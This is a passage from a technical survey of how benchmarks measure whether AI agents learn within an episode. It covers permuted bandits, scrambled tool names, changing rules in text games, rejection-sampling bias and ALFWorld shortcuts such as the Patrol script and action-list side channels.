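LLF-Bench's bandit permutes labels and sometimes resamples rewards, and its grid world resamples structure. A single task can also combine these operations. MazeRunner, a task in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), hides both the walls of a 15-by-15 maze and the order of the agent's five actions. The agent sees its position, the distance to the nearest walls and the coordinates of three goals, but it has to find out which action moves it in which direction.

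### A bandit with five actions

A small bandit problem shows how permuting affects scores. One of its five actions always gives a reward of 1, and the others always give 0. The agent has twenty tries per episode, and its score is its average reward per try.

A memoriser always chooses the action that was rewarded during development. A learner tries the actions in random order until one is rewarded, then repeats it. The rewarded action is equally likely to be anywhere from first to fifth in that order, so the learner makes between 0 and 4 unrewarded tries, or 2 on average. Its expected score is 18/20 = 0.9.

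| Agent | Best action fixed | Actions permuted at each reset |
|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Learner | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the best action never changes, the memoriser beats the other agent because it doesn't need to explore. If the environment permutes the actions at each reset, the memoriser scores 1 in a fifth of the episodes and 0 in the rest, so the ranking of the same two agents reverses.

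No other fixed policy would do better than the memoriser. Any sequence of twenty actions chosen before the draw has a one-in-five chance of a reward on each try, so it also averages 0.2.

### The margin over the best fixed policy

The same comparison works for any generator. Take the average score J(π, c) over all the contexts c that the generator can draw, weighted by their probability. The margin is

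margin = highest average of any adaptive policy − highest average of any fixed policy

An adaptive policy can use what the episode reveals. The margin between the best adaptive policy and the best fixed policy is the most an agent can gain by learning during the episode. It is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for the permuted bandit, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the maze with a random exit and four moves. If an agent's true average is above that of the best fixed policy, it must have used information from the episode.

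The margin can be small even if the environment changes at every reset:

- Too few tries. With one try per draw, the learner and the memoriser both score 0.2. With two tries the learner scores 0.3, and with five it scores 0.6.
- An uneven generator. Suppose that the first button is the best one in 60% of draws and each of the others in 10%. Always pressing the first button scores 0.6, while a learner that starts with it scores 0.95. The margin is half as large as with an even draw.
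- Similar payoffs. If one of two actions pays 90% of the time and the other 80%, any fixed choice averages 0.85 after shuffling, and no learner can exceed 0.9.

ALFWorld can change the house at a reset, for example, but a nearly fixed search routine still solves its tasks.

Wang, King and colleagues (2021) wrote the generator for *Alchemy* themselves, so they could compare agents with an almost perfect learner. In this 3D game, the agent dips stones into potions to make them more valuable. What each potion does depends on a hidden "chemistry", which stays fixed for ten trials and then changes. The ideal observer, a program that tracks every chemistry consistent with what it has seen, scored 284.4. An oracle that knew the chemistry from the start scored 288.5, so a good player loses few points by having to work out the chemistry.

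A simple program that dips each stone into random potions until the stone reaches the top value scored 145.7. It reads the stone's displayed value but stores nothing about the potions, so it is close to a fixed policy. The two trained agents scored 140.2 and 156.2. The better agent's improvement over the random program was less than 8% of the ideal observer's. Without the random program's score, 156.2 might have looked like evidence of learning. The agents date from 2021, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the comparison with a random program is worth copying.

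*More Rules, Longer Lists?* (2026) also uses a benchmark in which the score of an agent that doesn't generalise is known in advance. An agent practises on records with hidden rules and writes a program, which then has to handle five new inputs. A program that applies each rule only to the example that came with it scores 0.80 when there is one rule, 0.60 with two, 0.40 with three and 0.20 with four.

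For most environments, nobody can calculate the best fixed or adaptive policy. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo et al., 2025) estimates a related gap by training agents with different amounts of information. In Battleship, one agent sees only whether its last shot hit, another sees all its earlier hits and misses, and a third also sees the ships. A large gap between the first two agents' scores means that memory would help. The first agent can react to what it sees, so its score is a stricter baseline than the score of a fixed sequence of shots.

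This works only if the agents are otherwise alike. When Tao and colleagues hid parts of the observation in simulated robot tasks, networks with memory often beat memoryless networks that received the full observation. The type of network evidently mattered more in those tasks than the missing information.

### Why a count of instances overstates variety

Five actions can be arranged in 120 orders, but these orders give the bandit only five distinct problems. The four unrewarded actions are interchangeable, so 24 orders assign the rewarded action to the first button, another 24 to the second, and so on. An agent that has encountered the rewarded action in each of the five positions has therefore seen every distinct problem the generator can produce.

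There are n! ways to order n actions. If m of them behave identically, only n!/m! of these orders are distinct. Even this count can be too high, because two instances with different details may require the same behaviour.

*Alchemy* has 167,424 possible chemistries and about 124 billion possible starts to a trial, counting the stones and potions on the table. Dipping stones into potions at random still earns half the ideal observer's score. Wang and colleagues found that a single trial usually narrows the possibilities to a much smaller number.

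Removing duplicates doesn't fully solve the problem. *CAST* (2026), which trains language models on puzzle games, compares hashes (digital fingerprints) of starting boards to keep test boards out of the training set. This catches identical boards but misses mirror images, even when their solutions differ only in swapping left and right. A designer can put instances into a standard form before counting them, for example by sorting the bandit's actions by name and recording only which one gives the reward.

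Another complication is that the agent may be able to see the hidden parameter's effects. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) studies a grid world with a hidden wind that pushes the agent towards one of the walls. After a while the agent is usually at that wall, so its position reveals the wind's direction. The wall also blocks further drift, so the wind no longer matters much.

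They measure what is left to infer as "predictive headroom": how much better someone could predict the next state s′ if told the hidden parameter θ, when they already know the current state s and the action a. In the notation of information theory, this is

I(θ; s′ | s, a)

Knowing the wind provided an average of 0.87 nats of information (one nat is about 1.44 bits) across all positions in the grid, with every wind equally likely. It provided 0.62 nats at the positions that a randomly acting agent visited, but only 0.08 nats after Smirnov and colleagues accounted for what those positions already revealed about the wind.

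Moving the agent to a random position every ten steps, without changing the wind, raised the headroom from 0.08 to 0.41, and doing so every two steps raised it to 0.72. Moving the agent can therefore make a hidden wind matter, whereas strengthening the wind may not. In another version, where actions failed at a hidden rate of up to 90%, the headroom was low wherever the agent was, so moving the agent would have helped little.

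The measure is a limited guide for benchmarks because it covers only single-step prediction, and an agent that acts purposefully visits different positions from one that acts at random. But a designer who has the simulator can calculate the measure before testing any agent.

### Names that reveal the hidden parameter

LLF-Bench's bandit instruction includes the problem's name from the public library *gym bandits*, whose documentation explains what each name means. In BanditTwoArmedHighLowFixed, one action gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. In BanditTwoArmedDeterministicFixed, one action always gives a reward and the other never does.

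Shuffling hides which action is better, but a model that knows the library still needs only one try to solve the deterministic problem. In the 80/20 problem, a single reward makes it 80% certain that it has found the better action. An agent that doesn't know the odds would have to explore for longer. Without shuffling, the model could pick the better action immediately from the environment's name.

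A neutral name such as "Bandit 7" would stop helping once a developer wrote down what Bandit 7 was. It is safer to draw a meaningless name at each reset, or to leave the name out.

### ScrambleToolBench

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, August 2026) goes much further and removes the meaningful names from a set of software tools. The agent works in a simulated computer system with 28 tools for jobs such as listing files or testing a network connection. At the start of each episode, a tool like `read_file` gets a random name like `fn_x9`. The benchmark also disguises the names of the tools' inputs and outputs, and the words for success and failure. Only the commands for submitting an answer, skipping a task and ending the episode keep their names.

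An episode consists of five consecutive tasks, drawn from 20 templates and filled in with new files, ports or users. The agent has up to 100 actions for each task. It must find out what the tools do by calling them, and can carry what it learns into later tasks.

Toh and colleagues tested 15 models on 20 episodes in each of six conditions. One kept the original names and another scrambled them. Three more added a single difficulty to the scrambled version:

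- Drift. Between tasks, seven of the 28 tools swap names.
- Timeouts. Each valid call fails with a probability of 15%.
- Time limit. In some tasks, a certain command starts a countdown of ten steps, after which the environment resets the task's data.

The last condition combined all three. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which a model solved all five tasks.

| Model | Original names | Scrambled | With drift | With timeouts | With time limit | With all three |
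|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 90 | 85 | 65 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60 | 35 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 15 | 93 | 32 | 23 | 26 | 19 | 3 |

The six models are indistinguishable with the original names. Scrambling separates them, though three still solve everything. A model with a zero in the last column may still have solved some tasks; Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 2.85 of the five in that condition. Some of the low scores also reflect giving up early. Whenever GPT-5.4 failed in a scrambled condition, it had ended the episode before running out of actions, so a harness that discouraged this might have raised its score.

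Unlike the other operations, which act at the reset, drift changes a latent parameter during an episode, so it tests whether an agent can revise what it has learned.

The agent can do this efficiently by following the chain of swapped names. Suppose it has noted that `fn_a` reads files and `fn_b` searches them, but `fn_a` now runs a search. Another tool must now have the name `fn_b`, so the agent should call `fn_b` next. The seven tools swap names in a single cycle, so repeating this step leads to the file reader after six extra calls. A task needs four tools, and there is a 71% chance that at least one of them has moved, so the agent makes about 4.25 extra calls per task on average.

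After discovering a changed name, the agents rarely called the next name in the chain within three actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for random choice, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 14.1% of the time, compared with 10.6%. The agents mostly recovered by searching through the tools again.

Toh and colleagues report that Gemini used 5.6 times the efficient minimum number of actions to recover, and Claude 7.5 times. These ratios somewhat overstate the effect of drift, because the agents also used more actions than necessary without it. From the second task on, drift raised Gemini's average from 9.8 actions per task to 28.7, an increase of 18.9, or about 4.4 times the minimum. Claude's average rose by 20.6 actions.

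The efficient method also works reliably only if the agent has identified all 28 tools before the first change, which takes at least 47 calls. Neither model did this. Exploring everything first would still have taken fewer actions, about 85 per episode compared with Gemini's 155.

Giving the agent a structured memory for tool names and procedures helped in the harder conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 20% to 50% with all three difficulties, although with 20 episodes each, that difference could be due to chance. The model still didn't follow the chain reliably.

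### When scrambling removes useful knowledge

An agent can reasonably expect `read_file` to read a file, because names carry information in real software and using them is part of the skill most people want from an agent. The fall from 93% to 32% measures how much the models rely on names, which is therefore only partly a weakness. Toh and colleagues call the removal of all names a worst case. They point out that real tools may have misleading or outdated names, but a software update that makes seven tools swap names in a circle would be very unusual.

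The designer must decide which knowledge the agent may bring. Scrambling everything is a good way to isolate what the agent learns through interaction. A benchmark meant to predict performance at work would be more realistic if it kept most names and changed the behaviour of a few tools, as Lv and colleagues did in their map service. Reporting the scores with original and scrambled names side by side, as in the table, lets readers judge for themselves.

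### Difficulty that changes with the draw

Permuting the actions of the five-action bandit doesn't change its difficulty, but resampling the doors of a maze can, because the exit may end up one room away or eight. A low score on the maze may therefore be due to a weak agent or an unlucky draw.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests agents that read and edit the weights of neural networks. An agent could memorise where a certain feature sits in a well-known network, so the researchers reorder the network's hidden units. If two units trade places and keep their incoming and outgoing connections, the network computes exactly the same function. The memorised position is now wrong, but the problem is no harder. The researchers also retrain networks from new random seeds, which doesn't guarantee that the problem stays equally hard. All their reported runs used a single seed, so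 they don't show how much either change affects the scores.

When the structure varies, designers usually control the average difficulty. *Agentick* (2026) generates a new instance for every seed at four difficulty settings. Its designers tested the settings with four agents on 37 tasks, using 25 seeds for each task and setting. Average success fell from 0.55 on the easiest setting to 0.33, 0.22 and 0.17 on the harder ones, and every agent did worse with each increase in difficulty. These results confirm the order of the settings, but instances within a setting can still differ in difficulty. Cobbe and colleagues note that Procgen levels vary widely in difficulty within one setting.

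*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) examines which features of a randomly drawn environment predict failure. Agents search a grid for three keys and then leave through a door. The program draws the noise level and the share of hidden cells at random. Agents tended to fail more often the further they started from the door. Model rankings also changed with grid size. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 50% of episodes on the smallest grid, compared with 48% for Gemini 3 Flash, but in 28% compared with 42% on the middle grid, and 38% compared with 32% on the largest. With 50 episodes per grid size, some of these reversals are probably due to chance.

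Some of the draws may also have been impossible to solve. By default, the generator places only two of the three keys. The agent has to get the third from a hidden cell or from one of two special tiles, each of which has at most a 50% chance of yielding a key. On a grid without hidden cells, even a perfect player would fail at least a quarter of the time.

Impossible and trivial draws both shrink the margin between learners and fixed policies, because both score the same on them. If 20% of the bandit's episodes gave no reward whatever the agent did, and another 20% always gave one, the learner would score 0.74 and the memoriser 0.32, so the margin would fall from 0.70 to 0.42.

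### Checking each draw, and the bias this introduces

The usual way to avoid unsolvable instances is rejection sampling. The generator draws an instance and draws again if a solver finds no solution. This can be quick. *Anchor* (2026) produced 300 planning tasks, with constraints on things like sourcing and manufacturing, in 11 minutes, rejecting 732 sets of parameters.

A solver can also filter out instances that are too easy. *CAST* keeps a board of the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour only if the length of its shortest solution is within a target range. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) describes a puzzle generator that puts fewer rules on the grid if a puzzle has no solution, and adds rules and tries again if it has more than 50 solutions.

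But the instances that pass are more alike and more predictable than the full set the generator draws. The nine-room maze has 12 possible doors between neighbouring rooms. If each is open with a probability of one half, there are 4,096 equally likely layouts, with six open doors on average. If the designer keeps only layouts in which the agent can reach every room, 431 remain, with 8.8 open doors on average. A fixed policy that relies on a certain door being open is then right 73% of the time instead of 50%.

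The bias can differ between difficulty levels. *Anchor* rejected 253 draws to get 50 easy tasks, 243 to get 166 medium ones and 236 to get 84 hard ones, so the easy tasks are the most heavily selected.

A weak solver introduces another bias, because it rejects instances that are hard but solvable. For *Avalon* (2022), a benchmark of generated 3D worlds, people played 1,000 worlds to check that they were solvable. Nobody completed 26 of them in the first round, but additional players solved 20. The designers replaced the other six, along with four affected by software bugs, although only one of the ten turned out to be impossible.

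A strong solver can cause the opposite problem if it has information the agent lacks. A program given the whole maze can prove that a route exists, but the agent may be unable to find it within the step limit. *WeightBench* accepts a task if a reference solution scores at least 0.5 and beats a simple baseline by at least 0.2, and 39 of its 42 tasks pass. But for half of the 42, the reference solution uses information or methods that the agents don't have. Marasini and colleagues acknowledge that such a solution doesn't show that an agent could find one.

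*TRACE* (2026), unrelated to the search method of the same name, handles this more carefully. Its agents search operational data for the cause of a fault. The program that checks each episode is given the true cause but examines only the data the agent will see. It accepts the episode if the true cause's signal is detectable, stronger than any misleading signal and distinguishable from other causes. This makes the task fair, but it excludes faults whose signals are weaker than the distractions around them, which can occur in practice.

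Building solvable instances directly avoids most of the rejections. The random maps in Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a simple grid game, always have a path to the goal. If a generator draws a grid level and a task separately, the task may require something the agent can't reach. The generator can avoid this by drawing the level first and then choosing a task to suit it, but it has to account for the order of events. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), for example, a task that requires the agent to stand in front of a locked green door becomes impossible if the agent has already opened the only one.

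Constructing valid instances directly also biases the sample, but the designer can choose the bias. For the maze, a generator could start with one of the 192 layouts that connect all nine rooms with only eight doors, then open each of the other four doors with a chosen probability. Whichever method designers use, they should publish the rejection rate for each difficulty level and calculate the best fixed policy on the accepted instances, since the agent will face only those.

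## Changing the instance while keeping the rule

A benchmark can keep one hidden rule for a whole series of episodes and change only what the rule applies to, such as the characters, objects or layout. What the agent learned in earlier episodes then helps only if it learned the rule. By contrast, redrawing the latent parameters at every reset makes old answers useless, so the score depends on what the agent learns within the episode.

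Suppose the four corner rooms of the maze have floors of different colours, and the exit is always in the room with the blue floor. Each reset shuffles the colours and gives the agent a map of them, and the feedback shows only whether the agent has reached the exit. In the first episode the agent has to search. If it then notes that the exit had a blue floor, it can go straight there in later episodes, whereas a note that the exit was in the north-east is useless once the blue floor is elsewhere.

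| What changes between episodes | What is worth carrying over |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The answer, the rule behind it, or both |
| The instance | The rule |
| The rule | A good way of searching for rules |

A fixed rule leaks more easily than one that changes, because a developer can write it into the harness and a model can learn it from pretraining data. *Alchemy* (2021), a potion game, limits this risk by redrawing its chemistry every ten trials. *Witness* (2026), a set of puzzle games, tests trained agents on rules they did not see in training. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) redraws the names in its text games and requires the agent to apply a rule learned from demonstrations to a new goal.

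### Learn2Play Bench

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) contains 20 text games with unfamiliar rules. In an office game, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard doesn't. The agent receives a goal and a list of actions, but has to work out the rules from the feedback. The same actions always have the same result, and every episode ends with a score.

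In a game called Poisoner, the agent serves a king one dish at each of three banquets, choosing from a menu of eight. The king accepts a dish only if it is spicy, meaty, fragrant, soft and not sweet. Every menu has at least one dish that meets all five conditions and at least one that meets only four. The menus change from episode to episode, but these conditions stay the same.

Ten of the games change the instance in this way. The other ten repeat the same instance, so the agent can also build up a map or a list of recipes. Agents play ten episodes of the five hardest games and five episodes of the others. They play each game in three trials and start each trial with no memory of the others. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which is the best possible result where the researchers could establish it and an estimate elsewhere. The five hardest games count three times as much as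 the others in the averages.

The benchmark has two measures of improvement. Let y_t be the average score in episode t over the three trials.

- The learning gain is the mean of the last k scores minus the mean of the first k. In five-episode games k is 2, and in ten-episode games it is 3.
- The learning slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores, in points per episode:

slope = Σ (t − t̄)(y_t − ȳ) / Σ (t − t̄)²

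Here t̄ and ȳ are the averages of the episode numbers and the scores. Three invented series show how the measures behave:

| Scores in five episodes | Mean | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| 20, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 84 | 40 | 16 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The second agent learns everything from one episode, yet its gain and slope are lower than those of the first agent, which needs all five.

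The next table gives results over all 20 games for some of the agents. OpenCode is an open-source harness for coding agents, and Claude Code is Anthropic's harness. "Best" is the highest score in a trial, averaged over trials.

| Agent | Slope | Gain | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 6.59 | 27.1 | 62.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 6.30 | 25.2 | 51.1 | 72.5 |
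| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 5.88 | 23.8 | 56.1 | 76.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 5.22 | 23.0 | 61.0 | 80.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 5.13 | 21.3 | 53.8 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini, OpenCode | 1.83 | 9.2 | 22.3 | 34.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, full record of earlier episodes | 2.87 | 11.4 | 48.2 | 60.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory of earlier episodes | −1.08 | −5.1 | 36.6 | 53.4 |

The runs in the last two rows use a simpler harness and differ from each other only in memory. Without memory, Opus 5's mean score was still about three quarters of what it was with a full record, so a high mean is weak evidence of what an agent carries over.

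Li and colleagues also tested methods that condense experience into lessons or rules. With Kimi K3, the full record beat all of them on all four measures. With Opus 5, the best scores came from EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's prompt between episodes. But condensing can turn a single failure into a false rule. In one EvoTest run of a game about combining gems, one combination failed, and the agent's prompt then included instructions to avoid many others, including one that would have worked.

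The researchers report that the best humans scored 84.3 on the "best" measure, higher than every agent. This score is based on the top player of each game from 21 to 30 students, whereas each agent's score is an average of three trials. The average participant scored 43.6.

### The same games with and without changes

To isolate the effect of a new instance, Li and colleagues made a second version of each of the ten changing games, in which the rules are the same but the agent plays the first instance ten times. Comparing the changing games with the ten repeating ones wouldn't isolate this effect, because the games also differ in other ways. The table gives the learning slopes over ten episodes. Codex is OpenAI's own harness.

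| Agent | Same instance repeated | Instance changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenCode | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL, OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |
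| GPT-5.6-SOL, Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Over ten episodes, Sonnet 5's fitted line rises by 44 points when the instance repeats and by 20 when it changes. For Opus 5 in OpenCode, the figures are 37 and 32. Sonnet 5 would be the best learner of the nine if judged only on the repeated instance, but it has the second-lowest slope when the instance changes. Qwen 3.8 Max has the second-lowest slope when the instance repeats and the second-highest when it changes.

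Judging by the logs, some agents failed to carry over the rule from earlier episodes. In the tenth episode of the office game, three agents faced the same new bosses with a limit of 30 actions. Opus 5 had learned which objects on a boss's desk go with which preferences, so it often picked an effective action immediately, and it scored 137, the maximum. Gemini 3.5 Flash used one action to test each boss and scored 84. Sonnet 5 worked out each boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67. Sonnet 5's approach would have been sensible if the rule had changed too, so a benchmark that changes the rule might not have exposed this weakness.

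GPT-5 Mini failed more crudely in one trial of Poisoner. In three of the five episodes, it served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. Its notes included an instruction to keep choosing that position. Kimi K3 compared the dishes that the king had accepted in two episodes and worked out that sourness didn't matter.

These are single runs, and Li and colleagues present them as illustrations. GPT-5 Mini wasn't in the comparison of slopes, so its menu habit can't explain any of the drops in the table.

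### How much the slopes can support

Sonnet 5's drop is probably real, but the smallest changes in the table could be due to chance. Opus 5 without memory gives a rough idea of the noise. It can't improve by playing the same instance ten times, so its true slope there is zero, but its measured slope was −0.49. The drop of 0.59 for Opus 5 in OpenCode and the rise of 0.41 for Qwen 3.8 Max are about the same size.

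Li and colleagues give no margins of error for this comparison. For the changing games in the main experiment, they report a standard deviation in slope between trials of 1.08 for Sonnet 5 and 1.10 for Opus 5. If the variation was similar in both versions of the games, each model's drop has a standard error of about 0.9 with three trials per version. Sonnet 5's drop of 2.67 is three times that. The two models' drops differ by 2.08, with a standard error of about 1.3, so the evidence that Sonnet 5 depends more on the instance than Opus 5 is weaker. The true errors may be smaller, because most slopes in the main experiment cover only five episodes, and slopes measured over ten vary less.

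Extra trials would reduce this noise but wouldn't show whether the result holds for other rules, because all trials of a game use the same seed and so share one rule and one sequence of instances. The sequence can strongly affect the slope. In Roommates, where the player assigns tenants to rooms, Opus 5 without memory had a slope of −17.14 over five episodes in all three trials, so the later instances were evidently harder for it. Such effects seem to have largely cancelled out across the ten games, since Opus 5's average slope over ten episodes was −0.41 with changing instances, close to the −0.49 with a repeated one.

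A high starting score also flattens the slope. In Lost and Found, a game about returning property to its owners, GPT-6 Astra averaged 98.4 with a slope of 1.03, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 14.5 with a slope of 5.13. The same effect could explain why the slope rose for Qwen 3.8 Max and for GPT-5.6-SOL in Codex when the instance changed. An agent that masters the repeated instance in two or three episodes has little room left to improve, so its slope there is low and the comparison understates what it loses when the instance changes. Qwen's figures also cover only nine of the ten games. Testing both groups on the same unseen instance after the tenth episode would avoid the problem by making their scores directly comparable.

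The paper publishes the rules for the seeds it used, including the king's exact taste. These rules could be in a future model's training data, so later evaluations will need new seeds that also change the rules.

### Copying a demonstration

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses success rates instead of slopes. It gives the agent an arbitrary rule, such as which letter case to use in a notification, either as text or as a video of someone following it. It tests six models on 13 computer tasks, both in the demonstrated situation and on a new instance with the same rule.

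With text rules, average success was 65% in the original situation and 64% on new instances. With videos, it fell from 90% to 60%. The four weaker models dropped from 85% to 46%, and the two strongest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, from 100% to 88%. A video contains a series of actions that an agent can repeat without understanding the rule. A text rule contains no actions to copy, which is probably why success barely changed on new instances.

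Liu and colleagues also changed the rule while keeping the situation the same. Each task has three versions of its rule, and an agent that acts out of habit can satisfy at most one. With video demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra solved 49%, 49% and 76% of 37 computer tasks under the three versions, but solved only 38% under all three. Some of that decline is unavoidable, because succeeding three times is harder than succeeding once. None of the three models tested without any rule succeeded on more than about 8% of tasks, so prior knowledge contributed little.

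### Unseen members of a hidden class

Learn2Play Bench relies on novel rules to keep prior knowledge out. *More Rules, Longer Lists?*, also from October 2026, checks what a model knows before it receives any feedback. In one task, the agent writes a program that counts flight segments for each department of a company. Segments in "review queue B8" don't count, and the only example given of an airline in the queue is Lufthansa. The agent isn't told that the queue stands for the founding members of Star Alliance. During practice it learns that Thai Airways belongs to the queue and ITA Airways doesn't. The test then includes founding members it hasn't seen in the feedback, such as United Airlines, along with similar airlines that should still count.

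The benchmark has 20 series of tasks, each with four levels, and every level adds a rule of this kind. A candidate class had to pass four checks with the model GPT-6-Luna:

1. The model can name the class and knows most of its members, once it has some feedback and a hint that such labels stand for well-known groupings.
2. It can't identify the class from the label and the example alone.
3. With feedback but no hint, it recognises between a sixth and two thirds of the unseen members.
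4. With feedback and the hint, it classifies at least 80% of the remaining values correctly in the full task.

The first check is needed because a model without knowledge of Star Alliance would fail however well it learned. The second ensures that the model doesn't guess the rule without feedback.

An agent can pass the practice task by listing Lufthansa and Thai Airways as exceptions. The table shows what percentage of the test inputs with unseen members each method solved. ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet keep notes that the model updates after every attempt.

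| Method | GPT-6-Luna | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0 | 1 |
| Full practice record in the prompt | 13 | 49 |
| ACE | 8 | 59 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 8 | 60 |

With GPT-6-Luna, ACE passed 95% of the practice levels but mostly stored a list. Its programs left out the member revealed in practice 92.5% of the time, but left out the unseen members only 12.2% of the time. With the stronger GPT-6-Sol, the notes often contained the class itself, and both note-taking methods did better than the full record. Whether condensing experience helps therefore depends on the model doing it.

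GPT-6-Luna's lists could reflect caution, since two members and one non-member fit many possible rules. When the researchers told ACE that labels stand for well-known groupings, its result rose from 8% to 47%, so much of its failure came from lacking this assumption. But caution doesn't explain everything. In another experiment, practice revealed a further member after the first attempt, so the original list failed again. ACE added that member to its list and still left out the remaining unseen member only 9.5% of the time. With the full practice record in the prompt, the same change raised that figure from 19.5% to 42%.

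Each method ran only once per series, but a 50-point gap over 200 test inputs is too large to be chance. Some of the gap may come from how the researchers selected the classes. The third check removed classes that GPT-6-Luna generalised to easily, but no check did the same for GPT-6-Sol.

The required output also changes, from the largest department total in practice to the sum of all totals in the test. GEPA, the prompt optimiser that had added lessons named after individual tasks, wrote the practice output into its prompt, and 137 of its 160 test programs returned the largest total instead of the sum. Its average test score was 6.8%. After the researchers told it to leave the output format out of the prompt, the score rose to 49.5%, about the same as without any learning.

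## Shortcuts that survive randomisation

New layouts don't guarantee that an agent has to observe or learn anything about them. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), for example, presents a text game about household tasks built from 120 simulated rooms, with 134 test games set aside in rooms that never occur in training. The unseen rooms differ from the training rooms in layout and in their receptacles, which are the drawers, shelves and other places that can hold objects.

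Shridhar and colleagues also tested whether an agent could succeed by memorising moves. They trained one that received no pictures or text from the environment, and it solved none of the test games. This makes a memorised sequence an unlikely explanation for success, but doesn't rule out an almost fixed routine.

### A script that solves every unseen game

In November 2026, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, introduced LOOKOUT, a set of tests for what an agent actually reads. Its starting point is a script called Patrol. The script uses a table of how often each kind of object lies in each kind of receptacle in the training games. In a new room, it does the following:

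1. It visits the receptacles in order of that frequency and opens any that are closed.
2. At each stop, it checks one fact, which is whether the target object is there.
3. When it finds the target, it carries out the standard steps for that type of task, such as taking a bowl, cleaning it and putting it in a cabinet.

In one unseen kitchen, Patrol looked in cabinets 6, 5 and 4, found the bowl in cabinet 4 and finished the task in ten steps. It solved all 134 unseen games, in 9.7 steps on average. The benchmark's expert program solved 90.3%, although it has access to the simulator's hidden state. In the rooms that also occur in training, Patrol solved 138 of 140 games. In one of the two failures, the ladle was on a dining table that came after 27 cabinets in the search order, so the script ran out of steps.

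Patrol uses one fact per stop, so it isn't strictly a fixed policy, and comparing agents with the best fixed policy wouldn't reveal this shortcut. A language model that solves 90% of the games still had to learn the standard steps that Chen and Chen wrote into Patrol by hand, but its score doesn't show that it keeps track of the room or checks the results of its actions.

### The action list as a side channel

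Patrol doesn't need the description of the room. Many ALFWorld agents receive a list of possible actions at every step, and "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" is on the list only if the agent can see the bowl there. The list is therefore a side channel, an unintended source of information about the hidden state. A second version of Patrol, which reads only this list, also solved all 134 unseen games.

Chen and Chen then added decoys, so that the list at every receptacle included an action for taking the target, whether or not the target was there. The list-reading version's success rate fell to 18.7%, while the version that reads observations still solved everything.

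Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) noted in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* that if "unlock box" is a valid action, there must be a locked box, so a list of valid actions leaks information about the game. They trained small networks on 12 text adventures with the valid actions listed, then replaced all the text with meaningless codes. The average final score was 25% of the maximum with codes and 21% with readable text. When they changed the random seed from episode to episode, both versions scored about 17%. Each network trained and played on the same game, so even with changing seeds it could memorise which coded action earned points in which coded situation, without using language.

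Shridhar and colleagues also gave their agents a list of possible commands at first. The agents quickly overfitted and solved nothing in the version of ALFWorld with simulated physics, so the researchers made them write their own commands. Later work brought the list back. In July 2026, for example, *CAST* still gave its agents the possible commands at every step when it tested them on ALFWorld.

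Removing the list from existing agents is an unfair test because the list evidently also supplies the exact names the game expects. When Chen and Chen removed it, every agent scored zero, and one wrote "coffee table 1" instead of "coffeetable 1". Decoys avoid this problem because they keep the names in the list but stop it from revealing where the target is.

### What trained agents rely on

Chen and Chen tested four publicly available agents based on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Their developers had trained them on ALFWorld with PPO, GRPO or GiGPO, three of the reinforcement-learning methods in the ALFWorld-Para experiments. The table gives the percentage of unseen games solved under these conditions:

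- Blank: all observations are empty, but the action list is accurate.
- Decoys: the list contains the false actions, but the observations are accurate.
- Both: the observations are empty and the list contains decoys.
- Failures: each attempt to handle an object fails with a probability of 30%.
- False hint: the task text names a receptacle that doesn't hold the target.

| Agent | Normal | Blank | Decoys | Both | Failures | False hint |
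|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO-7B | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 64.9 |
| GiGPO-1.5B | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 | 67.2 | 61.9 |
| GRPO-1.5B | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 | 52.2 | 38.8 |
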